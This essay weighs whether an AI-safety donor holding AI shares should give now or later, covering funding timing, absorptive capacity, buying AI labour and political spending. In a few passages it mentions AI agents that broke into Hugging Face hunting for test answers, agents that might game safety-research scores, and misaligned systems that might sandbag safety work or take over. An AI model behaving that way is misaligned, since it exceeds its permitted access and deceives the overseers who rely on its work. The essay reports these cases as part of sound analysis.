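The clearest example came after the midterm elections that November. Democrats did better than expected, and the governor-elect of Texas had called for an immediate pause on data centres in the state. Zheng reports that Nvidia lost about 12% of its value, or $605 billion, in two days. AMD, another chip designer, fell 17% in one day, even though it had just forecast revenue growth of more than 80% for the next year. Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast for data centre construction on 2 November, but three days later it warned that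 the election results could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in the United States.

The losses spread well beyond chip makers. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) put the total loss at $3 trillion. People may oppose data centres because of their noise or demand for electricity rather than because they fear an AI catastrophe. Still, investors had learned that political pressure could limit AI companies' growth, and they sold.

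The effect of that lesson on prices may not last. Later that month, Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in a single day after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, a job he had recently resigned, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). That gain was larger than the two-day loss after the elections and had nothing to do with AI progress. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the listing price, but the company's value was still well below the $2 trillion that people had first expected, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).

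A lasting fall would hurt the engineer most if public money arrived at the same time. Suppose strict new laws halve the value of her shares while governments double total safety funding. With logarithmic returns and no change in need, a dollar she held would do a quarter as much good as one spent today. If the laws also made AI less dangerous, her money would do even less good, but losing some of it would matter less too. Now suppose governments add nothing and other safety donors' AI fortunes also halve, cutting total funding in half. Each dollar she has left would do twice as much good, but she would have half as many, so she would do about as much good as if she had given today.

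## Does money spent late buy less safety, or more?

The examples so far use an assumed value for the need factor, u, which is the value of a later dollar relative to a present one, leaving aside the effect of other funders. Some people think u is far above 1, because researchers will understand the danger much better when it is close. Others think it is far below 1, because by then it will be too late to train anyone or change a law. Both can be right, because u depends on the kind of work the dollar pays for.

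### Ord on early and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when people should do different kinds of work against threats to humanity's survival. He counted hours of labour instead of dollars, but most safety money pays for labour, so his reasoning also applies to money.

Ord's main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that the real problem was something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway. She could have achieved more by starting later with better information.

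Three other considerations favour early work. Course setting means correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better management and other lasting gains in ability, which people can use for longer if they make them early. Growth means using labour or money now to have more of it later. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early in a movement's life could lead to a hundred hours of work, although growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

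Some research also has serial depth, meaning that people must finish one stage before starting the next, like the floors of a skyscraper, so hiring more staff does little to speed it up. Ord was least sure about this consideration. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years early at most.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same effort made later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. That would put u above 10 for the research and near 0.1 for the growth. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or persuades other academics to study it, which he valued for its effect on growth and direction.

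Investing money is Ord's simplest example of growth, and nearsightedness is little problem for money because its owner can spend it on whatever turns out to matter. So someone who bought AI shares in 2014 to pay for safety work later was following his advice. But he was writing when the median expert in a survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and Ord expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If the danger is only a few years away, new recruits have little time to do more work than it took to recruit them, and researchers can already study systems much like the ones they are worried about. By Ord's reasoning, a larger share of the money should then go to direct work.

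### Cotton-Barratt's argument for early scenarios

Ord's schedule is hard to follow if nobody knows when the danger will come. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that many people who have not yet joined the field can help make AI safe if it arrives late, but not if it arrives early. The early scenario therefore gets less work in total, and with diminishing returns an extra unit of work does more good there.

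He compared two cases. In the "soon" case (S), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, so by 2035. In the "later" case (L), it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of an extra unit of work aimed at S, divided by the value of one aimed at L, is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be to that case, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time AI arrives. The r terms are inverted because Cotton-Barratt assumes logarithmic returns.

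Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that later AI would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so on these guesses work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

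A second model, in which work attracts more work, reverses the ranking. In this model, adding 1% to all past work on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on, and adding 1% takes less work when the total is small. The median guess was that L had received three times as much work as S, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on the later case is then about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

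The individual guesses varied widely. Using the median probability, the first model gives 0.15 with the lowest guess for each of the other two terms and about 20 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and he weakly favored more work on early AI. He also suspected that people avoided such work because they hate looking silly. If early AI has a 1% chance of happening, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time.

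The first model depends most on the guess that L would receive ten times as much work. If both cases received the same amount, the ratio would fall to 0.33 and work on later AI would be three times as valuable. The argument is therefore mostly about crowding rather than need.

But the uncertainty about dates does affect u. A gift made today can help whenever AI arrives, while money the engineer is still holding helps only if AI arrives after she gives it away. If there is a 40% chance she will be too late, her money must be about 1.7 times as useful as a gift today in the remaining cases just to bring u up to 1.

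### How quickly money turns into work

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can use well in a given period with the people and organisations it has. Suppose a research group has ten people and four years before transformative AI. Each experienced researcher can train one newcomer a year, so the group can double every year if it has the money. If it starts growing after the first year, it has 10, 20, 40 and then 80 people, for a total of 150 person-years of work. If it grows only in the last year, it has 10, 10, 10 and then 20 people, for a total of 50 person-years.

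At $200,000 per person a year, the faster growth costs $30 million in total and the slower growth $10 million. A donor who arrives in the fourth year with the $20 million difference can't buy the missing 100 person-years of work, because nobody has trained the people to do it. Hiring experienced engineers away from AI companies might help, but they would still need time to learn the subject and how to work together.

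Carol N argues, in a reply to MacAskill that Manifund published, that much of this preparation takes calendar time. A new organisation has to find out what it is good at and persuade outsiders to take it seriously. Grantmakers also need practice, so they have to make some grants this year to learn from their mistakes. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of her philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%.

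MacAskill and Carol N agree on more than you would guess from those percentages. MacAskill also thinks that the best use of money now is often to prepare to give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do this by helping charities grow, as Kaufman also argued. If so, the engineer can give to a good research group instead of looking for special preparatory projects.

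Some work has a long lead time even if AI becomes very capable. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, gave examples in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, including stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment, which somebody has to manufacture and store. AI might help design an agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would probably still have to meet and ratify it. A commenter on Manifund's reply added pilot factories and crop trials under nuclear winter conditions.

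Cotra also applies Ord's idea of serial depth to AI systems. A deep theoretical problem may need three or four insights, each of which depends on the one before. A hundred AI systems working in parallel may find the first insight sooner than a single system would, but none of them can start on the second until the first is found. According to Forethought, MacAskill has a similar worry about his own proposal, because learning to give money well may require real-world trial and error, which extra thinking can't speed up much.

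### Advocacy before politicians listen

Advocates also have reason to start early because they cannot choose when politicians will take an interest, and the interest may not last. A legislator who wants an AI law soon after an accident will look for a bill that somebody has already drafted, and will probably call people she already knows. If an advocacy group needs two years to hire staff and earn legislators' trust, one founded when ChatGPT was released would have been ready around the time governments were losing interest.

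In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says a proposal such as a treaty to slow AI development also takes years to become familiar enough for politicians to think of it in a crisis. A donor can support a candidate for a state legislature who may later reach national office, but this takes even longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers such support more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than if that happens in 2027.

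Elections have fixed dates, so donations meant to influence them have deadlines. Carol N expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and thought it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in government during an intelligence explosion. It is too late for the engineer to influence the November 2026 results, and she can affect the 2028 elections only if she sells her shares and gives before the campaigns end.

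Advocates also have trouble seeing far ahead. They may win a law that covers AI models based on the computing power used to train them, then find that developers have learned to build dangerous models with less. Repealing the law could be as hard as passing it. Waiting for the technology to settle down would not help much, since AI is likely to change faster in the next few years than it did in the last few. Advocates can instead ask for rules that depend less on technical details, such as requirements for outside testing or protections for whistleblowers.

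An advocacy group that already exists may still do more with a dollar during an alarm than before it. With its contacts and draft laws in place, it can hire more people to meet legislators while they are paying attention. So u may be well below 1 for founding a group during an alarm and well above 1 for expanding an existing one, though the higher value depends on somebody having paid to found the group earlier.

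### Research close to the danger

When Ord was writing, researchers had no AI agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, so they had to guess how future systems would be built and how they might misbehave. Researchers can now give an agent a task it cannot solve honestly and watch what it does. If later systems are even closer to the dangerous ones, researchers will learn more from an experiment, and officials may be more willing to act on the result.

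In a 2023 forum discussion about whether to slow AI down, one commenter wrote that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe. If that is right, u is at least 10 for most safety work, and late money spent on it would be at least as valuable as money today, even with tenfold crowding and logarithmic returns.

But the commenter added that the difference was smaller on average. Suppose nine early projects are worth 1 unit each and a tenth is worth 41, for an average of 5. If late projects are worth 10 units each, they are worth ten times as much as most early projects but only twice the early average. A donor who could recognise the exceptional early project should fund it now.

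The commenter was also comparing years rather than dollars. In the comment's example, losing a year now and gaining half a year later breaks even if later years are twice as valuable. The comment valued later years more partly because investment in safety grows as the risks become more immediate. That makes an extra year more valuable, because more people can use it, but it could make an extra dollar less valuable. If ten times as many researchers will be at work, delaying the danger by a year gains ten times as many researcher-years, while paying for one more researcher for a year still gains only one. The tenfold figure therefore shouldn't go straight into the formula for u.

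Research can also come too late to be useful. A method for detecting deception helps little if researchers find it after developers have trained the dangerous model, unless the developers are willing to stop and start again. Ord's argument is strongest for research done decades ahead, but today the choice may be between spending this year and spending two or three years from now. Researchers would probably learn less in that time than in the 25 to 35 years he had in mind, though AI systems are also changing faster.

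### Money in fast and slow futures

The comparison so far has been between dates, but mission hedging also requires comparing fast and slow AI progress. In a research note on short timelines, Forethought asks how much good people can do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

According to the note, researchers and policy experts who can start immediately can probably do the most in the 2027 world to reduce the risk that AI takes control from people. Funders can do more in a world closer to 2035. This is because it is hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars when there is little time to start projects or train people. With more time, funders can build organisations, and they may also be able to hire AI researchers for some time before AI systems become too powerful to control.

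Waiting longer also gives the money and the community time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would multiply by about two to six.

The note also gives two estimates of how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. They put the future's value about 30% and 50% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a few people in control of everything. On the higher estimate, lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as lowering it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world. These numbers are weak evidence, since Forethought calls several of them illegible guesses and admits that it could rank the 2027 world first if it repeated the exercise on another day.

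Limited absorptive capacity is a problem for the hedging belief whether or not those guesses are right, because AI shares are likely to pay best in the fast world, where money may be hardest to use. The problem is smaller for the engineer than for a billionaire, because a field that can't absorb $30 billion may easily absorb her $10 million. If she struggles to find a good use for it, that will mostly be because other donors have already funded the best opportunities, and the crowding factor already includes their money.

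The case for saving money to spend late is also stronger for donors who want to do more than prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on Manifund's reply, thinks late money will achieve little because people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N suggests that MacAskill disagrees because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value, so a donor could still do a lot of good by influencing which of them happens. For that purpose, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for AI research to become fully automated around 2045.

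### Hiring AI to do the research

The most ambitious argument for late money is that it could buy AI labour. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, more than 80% of her employer's grant money went to salaries. She said AI systems might be better than most of the people her employer funded within a few years, and that the money should then mostly pay for using AI models or renting chips to run them. She was open to holding billions of dollars in reserve until then. MacAskill and Davidson made a similar case on Forethought's podcast in 2026, arguing that AI that can fully replace human workers would end the shortage of people to hire.

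If AI models can do safety researchers' work, the amount of money the field can use well could grow very quickly. A charity could run a hundred equally skilled copies of a model instead of having to find, interview and train a hundred more people.

Other supporters of AI labour want to spend much sooner. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* calls for safety projects that could each spend more than $100 million on AI labour or computing power, and for total safety spending of $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two or three years. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues for using AI for each task as soon as it can help. AI may be able to do much of the technical work on testing and monitoring models well before it can help work out which threats matter.

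AI agents already do a good deal of research at the leading companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. According to Help Net Security, the company's automated "research intern" can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

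AI agents are less reliable without human direction. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

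Suppose a small project consists of three such tasks in a row, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. An agent with a 46% success rate would finish the project unaided about 10% of the time. At March's rate, it would have finished about 1% of the time. That chance grew eightfold in seven months, so a donor who waits may get much more independent work for the same price. But nine out of ten projects would still need a person to notice that something had gone wrong.

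Anthropic has tested AI agents on alignment research. Their task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. The copies worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

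At that price, $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours of AI research. But Anthropic's technical report notes that a test could score each attempt at this problem automatically, which is not true of most alignment research today. The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared when the method was used in production. So the agents were very good at raising a score on small models, but they had not yet found a method that made a commercial AI system safer.

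### Whether money would be the limit

OpenAI's use of AI shows that even a modest research group could spend a lot on it. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Giving the same amount to each researcher in a safety group of 50 would cost $30 million a year, not far below the roughly $35 million a year that Redwood Research gets from Coefficient Giving's recent grants. Money could already limit how much AI such a group uses.

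During an intelligence explosion, the group might be unable to buy the best models at any price, because a company with a large lead could keep its strongest models for its own research and sell only weaker ones. Cotra thinks this is less likely at the beginning, when several companies are closely matched and each needs customers. She is much less sure what will happen if one company's research then speeds up enough to leave the others behind.

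Computing power may also become very expensive, because AI companies will want it to build the next generation of models. Cotra suggests that a funder could own chips and rent them out until it needs them, or hold shares in Nvidia and other companies that gain when computing power is scarce. This gives the engineer another reason to hedge. If the price of computing power and the value of her shares both rise fourfold, she can still buy as much AI labour as before, whereas the same money held in cash would buy only a quarter as much. The shares protect her from the price rise but don't guarantee that anyone will sell to her, and even a funder that owns chips has to make a deal with a developer to run the developer's latest model on them.

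*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* points out that a safety method may require training a large model from start to finish, not just access to a finished one, and a company has to agree to set aside the computing power. Cotra guesses that the companies' plan to use AI for safety would most likely fail because they didn't use enough of it. She imagines a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people that assigns only 100 of them to safety. A donor's money can't raise that share directly, but advocates might persuade the company or the government to raise it.

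The funder's own staff could be another bottleneck. At the time of the interview, a grant usually began with a fairly junior employee and passed through two to four levels of approval. Cotra doubted that a funder would let a junior employee decide on a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour, and she didn't know what process should replace the usual one. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine leading such a funder and hesitating for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. A six-month delay would take up half of an intelligence explosion that lasted a year.

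People also have to be able to trust the safety work that AI does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and an agent doing safety research might find a similar way to raise its score without making anything safer. Cotra considers a worse case, in which misaligned systems help build more powerful AI while holding back on safety work. She is still fairly optimistic that people can get useful work from early systems by controlling them closely. Carol N objects to relying on AI for this work at all, because by the time AI can replace human workers completely, people may have lost much of their influence, and giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would look a lot like letting it take over.

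Outside groups can already turn money into research on problems that a computer can score, but they are short of people who can devise such problems and check that a high score reflects real progress. Access and computing power will probably run out before philanthropic money does for work that requires the strongest models or large training runs. Money spent now on good tests, reliable monitoring and agreements with developers would make later purchases of AI labour more useful. Without that spending, u for AI labour could be below 1 even when the models are excellent.

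The table shows how waiting a few years changes the usefulness of each kind of spending, leaving other funders' money aside.

| Type of spending | Effect of waiting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training people | Loses | New researchers need years to become productive, and those who start early can train others |
| Technical research that must follow a sequence | Loses | More money can't make up for missing stages |
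| Technical research on particular AI systems | Gains, while developers still have time to use the results | Later systems are more like the dangerous ones |
| Founding advocacy groups | Loses | Staff, contacts and draft laws must be ready before an alarm |
| Expanding established advocacy groups | Gains if an alarm comes | Politicians are readier to act, but perhaps only briefly |
| Preparing tests and access for AI researchers | Loses | Later AI labour is hard to use or trust without them |
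| Buying AI labour | Gains, if developers will sell it and people can check the work | Agents are quickly becoming able to finish more research unaided |

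## Which safety work stays short of money after others arrive?

Total funding for AI safety can grow tenfold while the budget for one kind of work stays the same. This happens if substitutability is low, meaning that money from one source cannot easily pay for the work that another source funds.

Suppose donors spend $900 million a year on research and $100 million on outside scrutiny of AI companies. Newcomers then raise the research budget to $9 billion and give nothing to scrutiny, while the engineer's shares quadruple. With logarithmic returns and no change in need, the two budgets give her very different answers:

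| Budget | Before | After | Good done by a dollar held, relative to one spent now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $900 million | $9 billion | 0.4 |
| Outside scrutiny | $100 million | $100 million | 4 |
| Both together | $1 billion | $9.1 billion | 0.44 |

If she means to fund scrutiny, she does four times as much good by waiting, even though looking only at the total would lead her to sell today. The figure could be higher, because all that research may give inspectors better tests. If that made a dollar of scrutiny twice as useful, she would do eight times as much good by waiting.

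The gap may still close even if the newcomers don't fund scrutiny, because some of the original $900 million probably came from donors who would be happy to fund either kind of work. If $200 million moves to scrutiny once research has plenty of money, the scrutiny budget triples and the engineer's figure falls from 4 to about 1.3. If all $900 million moves, the scrutiny budget also grows tenfold and her figure returns to 0.4. Work stays short of money only if the newcomers avoid it and the donors they displace don't fund it either.

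### Lobbying and elections

Political work is the most obvious candidate, partly because of American tax law. An ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. *stop donating to ai safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that a $1 million gift to a charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after federal tax. For the same cost, the donor could give only $659,000 to lobbying, so each dollar of lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. (Gifts of shares follow different rules.) The post adds that most private foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching programmes can give little or nothing to 501(c)(4)s, which would keep much of the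 money from Anthropic's employees out of lobbying.

Anthropic has also promised, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), that none of the shares in its new fund will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. Charity law did not require this promise. Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company so that it could move between different forms of giving.

The forum post concludes that research charities have ample money while advocacy has far too little. It cites more than $30 million for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving for MATS, a training programme for researchers. It puts the industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at more than $100 million, compared with $310,000 for the largest safety group registered as a 501(c)(4). As an example of what industry lobbying can do, it describes a bill that would have made chip makers fill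 American orders before selling to rival countries. The Senate passed the bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. Michael Dickens had already written in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research.

The lobbying comparison exaggerates the gap because it measures one group against an entire industry. Hundreds of organisations lobby on AI, and much of what they want has little to do with safety. The post also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025, and a reader replied with five more worth over $1 million each. But those five went to charities and universities, which cannot do much lobbying, so the correction only partly answers the post's complaint.

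A bigger problem is that the figures went out of date quickly. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group, a 501(c)(4), had raised $20 million of that in ten days. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) counted what safety groups and individual donors had spent on candidates by mid-October. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) compared spending by super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) added up what AI companies and their leaders had given to political groups linked to the industry.

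| Political money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by Public First Action | over $80 million | to 30 June 2026 |
| Spent on candidates by safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | election cycle to mid-October 2026 |
| Spent by safety and populist super PACs | $44.4 million | to 6 November 2026 |
| Spent by pro-industry super PACs | $27.9 million | to 6 November 2026 |
| Given by AI companies and leaders to industry-linked groups | over $180 million | to late September 2026 |

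These rows overlap, and not all of them measure safety money. The populist groups care mostly about jobs and data centres, and the last row includes money from Anthropic, which has backed the side that wants regulation. Even so, the industry's critics outspent its supporters in the election, which readers of the forum post a few months earlier would not have expected.

Some of this money came in response to the industry's own spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors, raise money and campaign for its candidates. He didn't want AI companies to frighten politicians into silence, as he thought crypto companies had done in 2024. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff had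 revolted against it.

So premise 2 of the crowding argument holds for elections, where a visible opponent helped fill the gap within about a year, but the money was unevenly spread. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks, one on each side, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Another dollar for or against Bores would have achieved very little, while neither side spent anything on most other candidates.

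Lobbying between elections may still be short of money, because campaign spending stops in November but legislators write bills all year. A reader of the forum post with five or six years' experience of lobbying in Britain found only one or two openings in AI safety after months of looking, which suggests that advocacy groups are shorter of money than of people. But in October 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI policy, wrote in reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that the AI Policy Network, one of his preferred groups, probably had funding for most of 2026, though he still thought it could use more.

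In the same reply, Stein-Perlman estimated that some gifts to politicians and political committees did about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He made that estimate before most of the 2026 money arrived, and he did not show how he reached it. Part of this advantage should survive, because American law limits what each person can give directly to a federal candidate, to $7,000 for the 2026 primary and general election together. A billionaire can't replace a thousand small donors, however much AI shares rise. Holding shares has almost no advantage for these gifts, since a tenfold gain won't let the engineer give a candidate ten times as much later.

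### Scrutiny that depends on AI wealth

Redwood Research, one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, is not short of money for now. But its large grants come from Coefficient Giving, which expects much of its future money to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan pointed out this dependence on AI valuations.

A crash in AI shares would also cut the inspectors' budgets. A group can protect itself for a while with grants fixed in dollars, as Redwood has. A donor can give an inspector the same protection by selling AI shares now and paying for several years of its work in advance.

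The other problem is donors' influence, since a report that leads to strict limits on AI companies could cut the value of the inspector's donors' shares by billions. No one has shown that Redwood softened anything for this reason, but the company under investigation was a competitor of Anthropic, and an inquiry into Anthropic would be a harder test. Donors can also have an effect without threatening anyone. If people who work at the same company, read the same material and take advice from the same grantmakers all prefer research that their employer can use, groups that call for binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest. A critic writing on the forum in 2026 proposed checking in five years whether this has happened, which would provide better evidence than current suspicions.

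There is already some evidence against the worry, since AI company employees do not all donate to the same side. Curi reports that an OpenAI researcher gave money to candidates who favour regulation while the company's president was funding the opposite side. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that a super PAC in the Public First network raised in one quarter. These donors were supporting laws that would bind their own employer, but Anthropic publicly supports the kind of regulation Public First wants, so they were not defying the company.

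Independent grantmakers reduce the danger too. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors separately from Coefficient, and governments pay for their own testing bodies. A group with money from several of these sources can risk displeasing one. It also helps if outsiders can see who funds a group, but in politics they often can't. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors behind it. Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million the group had raised by June, on condition that none of its gift went toward elections. The sources of the other $60 million are mostly unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much of this advocacy depends on AI wealth.

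The engineer has a small version of the same conflict. She owns shares in a chip maker, so she would lose money if the inspectors she plans to fund persuaded governments to restrict chip sales. She can remove the conflict by selling the shares before she donates.

### Limits on companies, treaties and small groups

If any advocacy stays short of money, it is probably the kind that would cost AI companies the most. *one year of pauseai uk* puts the running costs of PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a global halt to the development of more powerful AI, at about £100,000 a year. The group had confirmed funding only until the middle of 2026. Public First Action, which did not ask for a halt, raised several hundred times as much. PauseAI UK reports that attendance at its protests doubled about every seven months, so a lack of interest does not seem to explain its shortage of money.

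A small budget doesn't prove that another pound would do much good. Large funders may have examined such groups and decided that a halt is unachievable, or that protests put politicians off. But they may also have avoided these groups to protect their own reputations, in which case a donor with no reputation to protect has an opportunity that they passed up. A commenter on the forum post said that nearly all the charities that campaign openly about the risk of extinction were short of money because big funders, with a few exceptions such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, disliked the work. The commenter wasn't sure this would still be true a year later.

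It is harder to tell whether research on verifying AI treaties is short of money, because no budget for the field as a whole seems to be public. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, each would want to check that the other was complying without opening all its own data centres to foreign inspectors. One approach is to build chips that can report or restrict how people use them. Coefficient, a large donor, has funded early research on this approach at two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND.

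Verification might or might not stay short of money. A government that opposes regulation has little motive to pay for ways of enforcing it. But Anthropic has suggested that it would slow down if its competitors did, so it would benefit from being able to check on them. Its employees might therefore be more willing to fund verification than a campaign to halt their employer's work.

New organisations face a different obstacle because they are too small to be worth a large funder's time. A grantmaker who can examine 50 proposals a year could give out $500 million if the average grant were $10 million, but only $5 million if it were $100,000. More money in the field makes this worse, because each grantmaker then has more to spend and even less reason to look at a small group. Coefficient's shorter investigations and larger grants help it spend quickly, but they do little for a founder who needs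 $80,000 to test an idea.

This shortage should last longer than the one in election spending, because the people who bring the money also bring the problem. The engineer can help only if she is willing to do the examining herself or trust someone who does it for small donors. Her judgement may be worse than Coefficient's, but a small group's early failures cost little money, and if the group does well, later donors can expand it.

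### Coefficient Giving's estimate for outside donors

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) that it could usually offer other donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder. That range is an estimate of how much more cost-effective a grant is when money from other funders can't easily replace it.

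It gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient thinks are excellent, for instance to certain conservative groups that work on AI policy.
- Policy groups gain credibility from donors who fit their setting, such as European donors for a group that works on European law.
- One dominant funder has blind spots. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand its funding of technical research, and it was glad that another fund had been active there.
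- The field as a whole has too little money.

The last reason may be true, but it can't explain the multiple. If all of AI safety is short of money, Good Ventures' own marginal grants are also unusually valuable, so the ratio between the two doesn't change.

A group's need for varied donors can also let one gift bring in another. Suppose a policy group has $2 million from other people and will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, which gives another $2 million. If the engineer adds $100,000, Good Ventures can add $100,000 as well, so the group could receive $200,000 in total from her gift. Now suppose Anthropic employees give the group $10 million. Good Ventures is then well below the limit, so her $100,000 brings in nothing extra. Her gift could still be matched only at groups that also limit how much they take from people at AI companies, as an organisation that inspects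 those companies has good reason to do.

Coefficient had an interest in making this case because it was looking for donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, and it already advised more than 20. It did not publish the calculation behind the range. Its claim is somewhat more believable than an ordinary appeal for money because it includes an unflattering comparison with its own grants. However, the people who chose the recommended grants also estimated how good they were.

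The multiple of 2 to 5 is also more than a year old, and Coefficient has nearly tripled its own AI safety commitments since then. With logarithmic returns, that alone would cut the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant to about a third. If the grants it refuses had attracted no new money, they would now be 6 to 15 times as cost-effective as its marginal grants. If outside donors had also tripled their giving, the multiple would still be 2 to 5, but every grant, funded or refused, would have lost two thirds of its value. The engineer can therefore use the multiple to decide where to give, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to wait.

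Money that new donors displace may also leave AI safety. Reid (2026) announced on 30 November 2026, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that Coefficient and Good Ventures would spend $4.5 billion on global health between 2026 and 2028. They are spending faster because they expect other donors to bring more money to global health too. If other donors crowd into AI safety research, a funder with this many options will not necessarily move its money to protests or treaty verification.

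### Could the whole field still be far short?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large total spending on AI safety should be. His August 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), start from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers will spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from Covid.

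Those figures show what it would be worth paying to remove the danger completely. To find out how much to spend when money removes only some of it, Jones writes the risk of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and x is what each of N people spends. The constant α sets how well spending reduces the risk. People should keep spending until the extra safety that one more dollar buys is worth no more to them than the consumption they would give up for it.

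In the baseline, the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. People have ten years before they learn whether the catastrophe happens. Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones drew them at random from wide ranges 10 million times and calculated the best budget for each draw.

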